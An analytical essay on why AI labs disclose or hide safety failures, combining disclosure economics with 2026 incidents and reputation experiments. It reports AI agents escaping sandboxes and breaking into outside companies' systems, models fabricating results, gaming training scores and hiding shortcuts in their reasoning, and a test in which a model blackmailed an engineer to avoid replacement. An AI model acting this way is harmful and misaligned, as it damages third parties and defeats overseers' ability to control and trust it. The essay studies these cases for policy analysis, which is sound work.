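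Requiring companies to disclose bad news gives them less reason to look for it, and they can't disclose what they never find. Farrell (1986) and later Shavell (1994) observed that companies have more reason to gather information when they don't have to publish it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) worked out the consequences for society in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

In the lab example, suppose that a lab must pay for a review to learn its own record, and that customers assume no lab has done one. A lab that skips the review is worth 50. If disclosure is mandatory, a lab that does the review must publish whatever it finds, so it is also worth 50 on average and has no reason to pay for the review. If disclosure is voluntary, the lab can publish a record above 50 and stay silent about one below it. It is then worth 75 on average half the time and 50 the other half,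 or 62.5 overall. The review adds 12.5 to the lab's expected value, so the lab will pay for it if it costs less than that.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that must disclose what it learns about its product's risks still benefits from studying them, because the knowledge helps it set a better price. The benefit is smaller than under voluntary disclosure, so companies do less research. They found that either system can be better for society. A duty to disclose is better for the information companies already have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more. Voluntary disclosure can be better overall if the value of the extra good news that reaches customers outweighs the loss from the bad news that companies suppress.

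The paper also finds that legal liability makes little difference to the answer if a company pays for harm only when it was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for all harm regardless of the care it took, so customers don't need to know the risk because they are always compensated. That result depends on victims knowing whom to claim from. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have claimed compensation without a notification.

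It is uncertain how strongly the incentive not to look for problems affects AI labs. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, companies study a risk only to decide what to tell customers and what to charge them, whereas a lab also monitors its agents to prevent damage and build better models. A duty to disclose probably won't make a lab stop monitoring its agents. It could more easily discourage searches through old records, such as Anthropic's review of its test runs, where much of what a lab finds is embarrassing and too late to prevent.

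Governments can counter this by requiring companies to search for risks as well as disclose them. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would clearly be better if a government could regulate the search for information perfectly. In practice, regulators know too little to do that, and their rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not with a heavier one. A rule for AI labs would have the same problem, because someone would have to specify which logs a lab must read, and how closely, before anyone knew what misbehaviour to expect.

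### Do people read silence as bad news?

All of these models assume that customers draw the right conclusion when a company says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption experimentally in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The other, the receiver, then had to act with or without it. Participants used computers and did not talk to each other. Jin and colleagues paid them in cash and told them that their earnings would depend on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance.

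Unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders also told the experimenters how they expected receivers to behave. These expectations were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. The senders who kept quiet had correctly judged that some receivers would give them the benefit of the doubt.

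A lab can gain by hiding a bad record even when most of its customers understand exactly what silence means. In the basic case, every lab knows its record and publishing is free. If a quarter of customers treat a silent lab as average and value it at 50, while the rest infer that its record is below the disclosure threshold T and value it at T/2, silence is worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × T/2. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of 20, so labs with records below 20 stay silent. If half of the customers are trusting, the threshold rises to 33.

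Receivers made these errors when they had no repeated feedback, which is the main reason to take the result seriously for AI. Customers seldom find out what an AI lab has withheld, so they have few chances to learn from it. However, the players in the experiment didn't have security teams, as corporate buyers do, or journalists and researchers to warn them. An article on the experiment in VoxEU, an economics publication, advised policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence".

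### How well the theory fits AI labs

Dye's assumption that a silent company may have no news to disclose fits AI labs better than it fits many of the companies economists usually study. Smith asks how a company could lack useful information about its own earnings. But a lab can easily be unaware of its own safety failures, as OpenAI was when it overlooked several incidents for weeks or months. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think that a silent lab may not know of any failures, which benefits a lab that is hiding them.

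The standard models fit less well on timing. In them, a company either knows its record or doesn't, and customers judge it once. But a lab may learn of a failure long after it happened, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. Customers could allow for this by judging a lab more harshly the longer it stays silent after a failure. If a lab has a 20% chance of having discovered a failure after one month and a 90% chance after six, the threshold falls from 47 to 24 over that period. But customers can only make that adjustment if they know when the failure happened, which they can't if nobody outside the lab has noticed it.

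Late discovery also undermines the first step of unravelling, in which companies with excellent records set themselves apart from the rest. A seller can prove that a box holds 100 apples, but a lab can't prove that it has had no safety failures, because it may later discover one that has already happened. On 22 July 2026, for example, Anthropic did not know about three incidents that it was about to find, so a claim to a clean record would have been false. If the best labs can't credibly show that they are the best, the next best are under less pressure to disclose their own records.

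Customers may also misread what labs disclose. The theory assumes that they can tell a good record from a bad one, but a lab's long list of incidents may simply reflect careful monitoring. Grossman thought disclosure laws were most useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Before July 2026, for example, few people would have thought to ask a lab whether its agents were leaving each other notes.

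He also described how sellers can use a warranty to show quality that they can't prove. A seller who promises to pay if the product breaks down is unlikely to be hiding a bad one. This works when the buyer can see the breakdown, so a lab could credibly promise to compensate customers whose files its agent deletes. The same promise would be worth much less for failures that only the lab's own staff can see.

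Companies care about more than how customers value them today, which can give them reasons to disclose bad news. Smith reports that managers do so more often than the standard models can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, fear lawsuits if they speak too late, or expect the news to affect later sales. Labs have all of these motives, and their employees may reveal safety failures even if the labs don't.

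Perhaps the largest gap is that the people who most need the information often do not pay the lab. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had broken in so that it could secure its systems, whether or not any ChatGPT subscriber cared. If customers are nearly indifferent to harm done to others, they might value a safety record at between 0 and 10 instead of between 0 and 100. In Verrecchia's model, any disclosure cost of 5 or more would then keep every lab silent, including the safest.

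## How does competition between labs change what they disclose?

Competition gives a lab reasons to hide its safety failures, because rivals can use the details, win over worried customers or ship products while the lab fixes the problem. But competition can also expose failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and within about two weeks the public knew that models from three labs had broken into other organisations' systems.

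### Detail that helps rivals

To explain why an agent misbehaved, a lab may have to describe how it trained the model, and labs compete on their training methods. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to find the cause of a serious incident, outside researchers need to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, test what happens when parts of that data are left out. A lab could hardly publish everything this work requires without greatly helping its competitors.

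Labs have shared more with METR than with the public. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents, four rival labs gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. METR calls the report the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risk from agents that labs use internally. Some of those agents had escaped sandboxes or given themselves extra access, and others had made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Proprietary cost is a good explanation for why the labs were willing to tell METR about such incidents, since METR doesn't sell a competing model.

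Competition is a weaker explanation for labs' silence about what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discloses a surprising amount about training. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to game its scoring. In April, it froze changes to its training environments, the tasks its models practise on, for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. A competitor could learn from the post that flawed tasks cause misbehaviour, but couldn't use it to copy Anthropic's tasks.

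Anthropic used details that OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face breach to build simulated scenarios, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them. In these simulations, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on flawed tasks tried to break out and attack other systems, while none of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped a rival, but mainly to make that rival's models safer. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold training data, but a poor reason to withhold dates, warnings or staff decisions.

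### Customers and release dates

Businesses were willing to pay significant money for coding agents because the agents can work unsupervised, according to Fortune (2026). News that an unsupervised agent broke into another company damages that selling point, and customers can switch to a rival's agent.

The labs' own accounts suggest that they worry about how buyers will react. Anthropic wrote in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. OpenAI later said it had found no other activity matching the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Both statements may be accurate, but they are reassurances for buyers and of little use to the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

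Repairs also take time. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It then paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying its Astra model because hackers might use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Two days earlier, Meta had launched a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

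OpenAI delayed Astra because of what the model could do, so the case shows what a lab can lose by being cautious, rather than by disclosing a fault. But the two are hard to separate, because a lab that announces a serious fault will find it awkward to release the model the next week. A lab that keeps quiet, or never looked for the fault, can stick to its schedule.

Speed affects how many of its own failures a lab finds in the first place. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was making training environments faster than its systems could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well". Anthropic's account of its training supports her criticism. It is less clear that haste caused the July incidents, which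 Anthropic attributes partly to a misunderstanding with a contractor.

### Investors before a stock-market listing

A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid bad news. Anthropic was in that position when it published its three incidents on 30 July 2026, having submitted a confidential draft of its listing papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on 1 June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company added that the evidence probably still supported a rating of "very low". The planned listing may have made Anthropic more secretive, but it didn't stop either disclosure.

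Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour by its models inside the company could undermine its coding and safety research, because the models write much of its code and do a growing share of that research. It adds that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

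Most of the passages that journalists quoted are about what could go wrong. One is closer to an admission. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", but the quoted sentence gives no date, model or victim. Investors could have learned much more about what Anthropic's agents had done from the July report.

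The law partly explains this style, because investors can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out something important. The safest course is therefore to warn of everything in general terms, which also reveals nothing to competitors. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Grossman warned that broad disclosure laws could have this effect. The length isn't good evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly publish long lists of risks before they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

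Anthropic's shareholders also have less power than most. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders, and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors who think the company publishes too much bad news can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. The bad news didn't prevent Anthropic from listing on 19 November at $83 a share, in what the Associated Press reported was the biggest initial public offering ever.

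OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because of its work on safety and alignment, and called this an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). The delay could encourage disclosure because OpenAI has less need to look trouble-free to new shareholders. It could also reduce disclosure because OpenAI doesn't have to publish a prospectus with legal penalties for omissions.

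The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, while streamlining the company before a listing. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. Neither account shows that OpenAI withheld an incident to please investors.

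### What happened after OpenAI went first

In the review that it began after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic looked for tests in which its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Six of the 141,006 test runs led to break-ins, and Anthropic grouped these into three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the company was real, and it carried on.
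- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In its report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed how its own case differed. Anthropic had found the incidents itself, its models had used an internet connection that somebody had left open, and its newest model had stopped on its own.

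In July, Anthropic judged that the problem was mainly operational. In its 31 August post, it blamed operational security and "two alignment issues": biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic knew more by then, so it may have changed its mind. But readers compared the July account with OpenAI's, at a time when the comparison was most valuable to Anthropic.

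Next, The Information reported, based on unnamed sources, that an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta then confirmed the break-in. CNN dates the confirmation to Wednesday 5 August (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), but Fortune dates the original story to the following day. Either way, the news came out within about a day of the launch of Meta's coding agent.

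Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, the testing contractor that Anthropic had also used. According to CTV News, Meta said its own investigation was still open and that the model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Meta also said the model's target was a fictitious company that shared its name with a real one, the same mix-up Anthropic had described in its first incident. The two labs may have run the same exercise, and perhaps even hit the same victim, though neither has said so.

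Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside machine. According to ITPro, Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records quickly, and the agents missed some of the relevant runs. Staff found those runs in August while preparing files for METR. The main text of the 31 August post discusses the other three incidents but not this one. Anthropic may still have been checking it or contacting the victim.

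### Two explanations for the timing

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's admission made it easier for other labs to disclose. The second lab to report a break-in attracts less attention and can point to the first. Meta did this openly in its statement, and Anthropic did it more subtly by listing how its case differed from OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) then presented Anthropic's news as the second such case that month.

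However, the dates suggest that OpenAI's admission mainly changed what Anthropic knew. Anthropic says it did not know about the incidents until 23 July, so it had not been withholding them until it was safe to publish. In terms of Dye's model, the admission raised the chance that Anthropic knew its own record. It may also have made publishing less damaging, but no similar earlier case at Anthropic shows how it behaved without a rival's example.

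A more cynical explanation, that labs disclose when a rival is taking the criticism, fits some disclosures but not all. Anthropic published while reporters and politicians were asking questions about OpenAI. But no rival was taking the criticism when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Anthropic had also been describing misbehaviour in its system cards for some time, when no rival was in the news for a break-in.

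Going second did not spare Anthropic criticism. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, complained that the labs did not seem to be "even looking". CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's news supported the case for mandatory testing, and that OpenAI's own investigation had by then found further containment failures. OpenAI did not take advantage of the criticism of Anthropic that week to publish the details, though the cynical explanation predicts that it would have.

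What outsiders already knew is a better guide to most of these cases:

| Failure | Who outside the lab knew something | First public account of the lab's role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which was investigating | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Irregular and the victims Anthropic could reach, because Anthropic had told them | Anthropic, 30 July |
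| Meta's break-in | The people who spoke to The Information | The Information, 5 or 6 August |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | METR was about to receive the files | Anthropic, after 31 August |

The same pattern appeared in April 2026, when nobody was writing about OpenAI's agents. After a report surfaced, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

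Anthropic's first three incidents are the exception. The victims it reached had noticed nothing, so on 24 July it could probably have kept them quiet for a long time. Its decision to disclose them is the best evidence that one lab's admission can lead another to reveal failures that no outsider had found, but it is a single decision by a lab that markets itself on safety. After Anthropic's report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta's case adds little evidence, because it involved the same contractor and came out through the press.

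### Google's accident in training

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a safety failure that harmed no one. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, partly because it had learned not to mention them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google used the episode to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

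OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted to similar accidents. Anthropic's post of 31 August says that "a fraction of runs" had trained on models' written reasoning by mistake, but doesn't give the fraction or measure the effect. Google's figures are more useful to other labs because they show what the mistake does to a model.

This sort of disclosure carries little risk for a lab. Nobody outside Google had lost data, no customer had a complaint, and the story supported an existing Google policy. It appeared in a post about how responsibly Google had developed a new model. Google deserves some credit because no outsider could have forced it to publish the story, but the disclosure reveals little about how the company would handle a break-in by one of its agents.

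### Why counts of incidents do not rank labs

The number of incidents that a lab publishes depends on how many failures it has, how many of those it detects and how many of those it chooses to publish. Suppose two labs have these records:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Failures detected | 32 | 20 |
| Share of those published | 50% | 25% |
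| Failures published | 16 | 5 |

Lab B has two and a half times as many failures as Lab A but publishes only about a third as many incidents, so ranking the labs by published incidents makes Lab A look worse. The count can also mislead about a single lab over time. If Lab B starts to detect 60% of its failures and still publishes a quarter of those it detects, its published total rises from 5 to 15, although its models behave no worse.

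Labs and databases also count incidents differently. Anthropic counted four break-ins at the same company as one incident. The OECD's monitor seems to have listed Meta's break-in twice, so anyone counting entries would attribute two failures to Meta. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. AI wrote both summaries.

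A rate is more informative than a count. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, a figure few outsiders could have guessed, though the fourth incident later showed that the search had missed some runs. Labs' rates are comparable only if their tests are similar. A lab that gives its agents difficult hacking tasks with the safeguards off will see more break-ins than one that tests them on spreadsheet work.

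The problem is worst for labs that are missing from the record. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on only four labs, so it can't show how xAI or the leading Chinese labs compare. None of those labs appear among the 24 incidents that METR collected from public material, but neither do Google and Meta. Absence from these lists doesn't show that a lab has had no safety failures. Several Chinese labs let anyone download their models, so outsiders can test them, but this doesn't reveal what agents did inside the company during development.

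### Would agreed rules help?

Rivals might all be better off with a rule that made each of them publish, even if none wants to go first. Imagine two labs, each with one undisclosed failure. Publishing costs a lab 4 in staff time and trade secrets. If only one lab publishes, it also loses customers worth 6 to its rival. If both do, customers have no reason to move. Each lab gains 7 from the lessons in the other's report. The results are as follows, with Lab A's first:

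| | Lab B publishes | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A publishes** | 3, 3 | −10, 13 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | 13, −10 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A does better by staying silent, and the same is true for Lab B. Both end up with 0, when they could have had 3 each if both had disclosed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule requiring disclosure would fix it. The numbers are invented, but a lab can learn from another's disclosure. Anthropic, for example, searched its own records and strengthened its sandboxes because of what OpenAI had published.

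Anthropic makes a similar argument about speed. It wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, because a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to those that don't. The word "lawful" matters because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A rule on reporting failures is probably easier to defend than one on when to release products, because it gives customers more information without limiting what they can buy.

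As a more modest step than a full agreement, METR has proposed that every lab log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Common logs would also make the labs' numbers easier to compare.

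Under any duty to disclose, a lab that doesn't look for failures has none to publish. It could obey the rule and still collect the 13, so the rule would put the labs with the best monitoring at a disadvantage.

Another difficulty is that labs that write their own disclosure rules have reason to keep them narrow. If a rule had covered only alignment failures, Anthropic could have argued on 30 July that it mostly didn't apply to its three incidents, though by 31 August Anthropic had revised its view of them in a way that would have made the rule apply. A rule covering any unauthorised access to someone else's systems would have applied to those incidents from the start, and to Meta's.

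Finally, an agreement binds only the labs that join. Even when every member publishes, the members lose customers if those customers can move to a lab outside the agreement. With the numbers above, two labs that publish while a third stays silent could each lose 6 in customers and end up at −3, worse than if they had never signed.

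## Does admitting a failure hurt a lab's reputation or help it?

Admitting a failure probably hurts a lab's reputation, but less than having someone else reveal it. The best evidence comes from other industries. In experiments, people trust a company more when it announces its own bad news, and share prices fall less after cyberattacks that companies disclose than after those that outsiders uncover. These findings don't show that a lab gains by publishing a failure nobody would have discovered.

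Critics and defenders of the labs disagree about whether admitting a failure hurts or helps a lab. Some think a lab that admits one faces headlines, hearings and lawsuits that a silent rival avoids. Others suspect that labs welcome the attention, because an alarming failure makes their model look powerful.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Willison quotes a passage from the card about tests in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, puts the rate at 84%.

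Anthropic had invented the company, the engineer and the affair for a narrow test scenario. It said the blackmail occurred when the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

News articles explained most of this, but their headlines did not. Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025) mentions the fictional test in its opening lines, but someone who saw only the headline would think the engineer was real. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, reads like a general rule about the system's behavior. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), also leaves out the test.

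The BBC article quotes a researcher as saying that blackmail appears "across all frontier models". If that is right, Anthropic got the headlines for a fault its rivals shared, because it had looked for the fault and published what it found.

This is a good example of how candour can hurt a lab more than silence, but the only visible harm was in headlines. The coverage doesn't show that Anthropic lost customers, and the company kept publishing similar findings in its system cards. Some of the coverage may even have helped it. Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it had used the third of its four risk levels for the first time.

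### Police and politicians

OpenAI took a more concrete risk when it admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement, so OpenAI in effect named itself as the source of a reported crime. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

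Within days, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, called the incident "extremely alarming" and wanted safety testing and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

A lab that stays silent avoids these consequences only until someone finds out. If an outsider reveals the failure, the police and politicians can also question the lab about hiding it.

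### Was the Hugging Face breach staged?

Some people thought OpenAI had arranged the breach, or at least its discovery, to show off its models. On 23 July 2026, Willison linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was *The first known runaway AI agent* or "a very bad marketing stunt". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported the suspicion, said there was no evidence for it, and cited news reports that OpenAI's own safety teams were alarmed.

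The sceptics had some grounds for their view. OpenAI's announcement ended by inviting other defenders to "apply for trusted access", a programme that gives selected organisations its models for cyber defence. Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the incident highlighted how good the models were at cybersecurity. The invitation also had a reasonable purpose. Hugging Face had complained that the safety filters on frontier models blocked its analysis of the attack, and OpenAI brought the company into the programme so that it could use models without those filters.

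The case against the staging theory is much stronger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the theory "ridiculous", because OpenAI lost control of its models, which hacked one of its partners, and didn't notice for several days. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as saying that "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" is not a marketing pitch.

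The order of events also makes a stunt very unlikely. Hugging Face published first and went to the police, so OpenAI would have had to deceive both Hugging Face and the police, or persuade Hugging Face to file a false report. It would also have had to fool METR and Redwood Research. A company inventing a flattering story would be very unlikely to add that its staff had missed two warnings.

A milder criticism is that OpenAI used a real failure to promote itself. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down what had happened. She objected that OpenAI talked about a partnership with a company whose systems it had compromised. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release would have been written by lawyers, not his marketing team.

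Others criticised the idea that a model had gone rogue. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that this framing blames the model instead of the people who ran the experiment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, said that if a chemical company's product ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, nobody would marvel at how potent it was.

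These critics have a point. OpenAI's July announcement emphasized the models' skill, and the missed warnings came out five weeks later. A customer may be impressed that an agent can find an unknown software flaw, but is unlikely to be impressed that on-call staff saw a warning and let the test continue. If admissions do advertise a lab, they probably do so through details about what the model can do.

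### Were Anthropic's warnings about Mythos inflated?

Anthropic had faced a similar accusation in April 2026, over a warning rather than an admission. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic warned that the model had found tens of thousands of bugs across nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

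A lab that restricts a product while praising its power invites suspicion. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos and that Anthropic was planting "seeds in the hype garden". By May, early users had told Axios that people still had to direct the model and check its work, and outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) concluded that the fears were exaggerated, although one person it interviewed said that Mythos could find more flaws with less detailed instructions than earlier models needed.

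Even people who had taken the warning seriously were unsure. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had been criticised for an alarmed explainer video, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put himself at "50/50".

The tests mostly support Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separated two skills that the argument had often mixed together.

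The first is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

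The second skill is finding flaws, and the evidence for it is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos reported one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that it probably raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

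Anthropic's warning was therefore largely accurate and probably also good publicity.

But a reputation for building dangerous models can also hurt a lab. Forlini reports that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns. It isn't clear that Anthropic's own warnings prompted this, but a lab that advertises its models by frightening people should expect governments to notice the warnings too.

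### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists call revealing your own bad news before others can "stealing thunder." *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) tested whether this helps companies. In the first experiment, 65 Dutch students read an invented news article about a cholesterol drug that could cause headaches. Half the articles said the company had announced the problem itself, and the other half said an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company came forward, 59% ordered one, compared with 13% of the others.

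The next two experiments, with 71 and 74 students, used a chemical spill and an insurer that had rejected valid claims. People trusted a company with a bad reputation more when it confessed first than when somebody else broke the news. Confessing first made no difference for a company with a good reputation. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people don't expect candour from a disreputable company, so they give it more credit for confessing.

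In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), a later experiment with 273 Dutch participants, companies with good reputations ended up more trusted after confessing than companies with bad ones. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a disreputable company can gain more from confessing than from being exposed and still end up less trusted than a respected company that confesses.

The 2018 experiment also found that the type of crisis matters. It tested product harm and moral harm, and confessing first worked better than being exposed when a product had caused harm. An agent's break-in could be either type. It looks like a faulty product if the sandbox leaked, and more like a moral failure if managers ignored warnings.

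Other experiments give some idea of how a lab should confess:

- **Without a sales pitch.** Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that the benefit disappeared when participants were aware that the message was meant to persuade them. OpenAI's invitation to join its cyber-defence programme may therefore have cost it some goodwill.
- **Quickly.** Muzatko and Bansal (2023), in *It pays to be forthcoming*, told one group that an online shop had announced a data breach as soon as it was discovered, and another group that the shop had waited two months. The delay cost the shop more trust, and it remained less trusted even after offering customers protection against identity theft.
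- **With an account of how the fault came to light.** Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments about an invented politician or doctor. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Across the six, people found the wrongdoer more trustworthy and credible if he explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem.

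The last result is useful to a lab that doesn't yet know what caused a failure, because the lab can still explain how it found the failure. Anthropic did this in July when it described its search through old test runs. Such an explanation is risky if it flatters the lab, as OpenAI's did in July when OpenAI said it had discovered the activity itself.

These experiments have limits. Most participants in the first and last sets were students, who read about a company or person they had no dealings with and answered straight away. More importantly, the experiments nearly always compare confessing with being exposed. When only a lab's staff can see a failure, there is a third possibility, that nobody else ever finds out.

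### Share prices after disclosed and hidden cyberattacks

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied that choice in 276 cyberattacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when someone else revealed it. Companies called the remaining 86 immaterial or did not respond to reports of them.

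| Who revealed the attack | Cases | Average fall after three days | Average fall after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 143 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| An outsider, after the company kept quiet | 47 | 1.5% | 3.6% |

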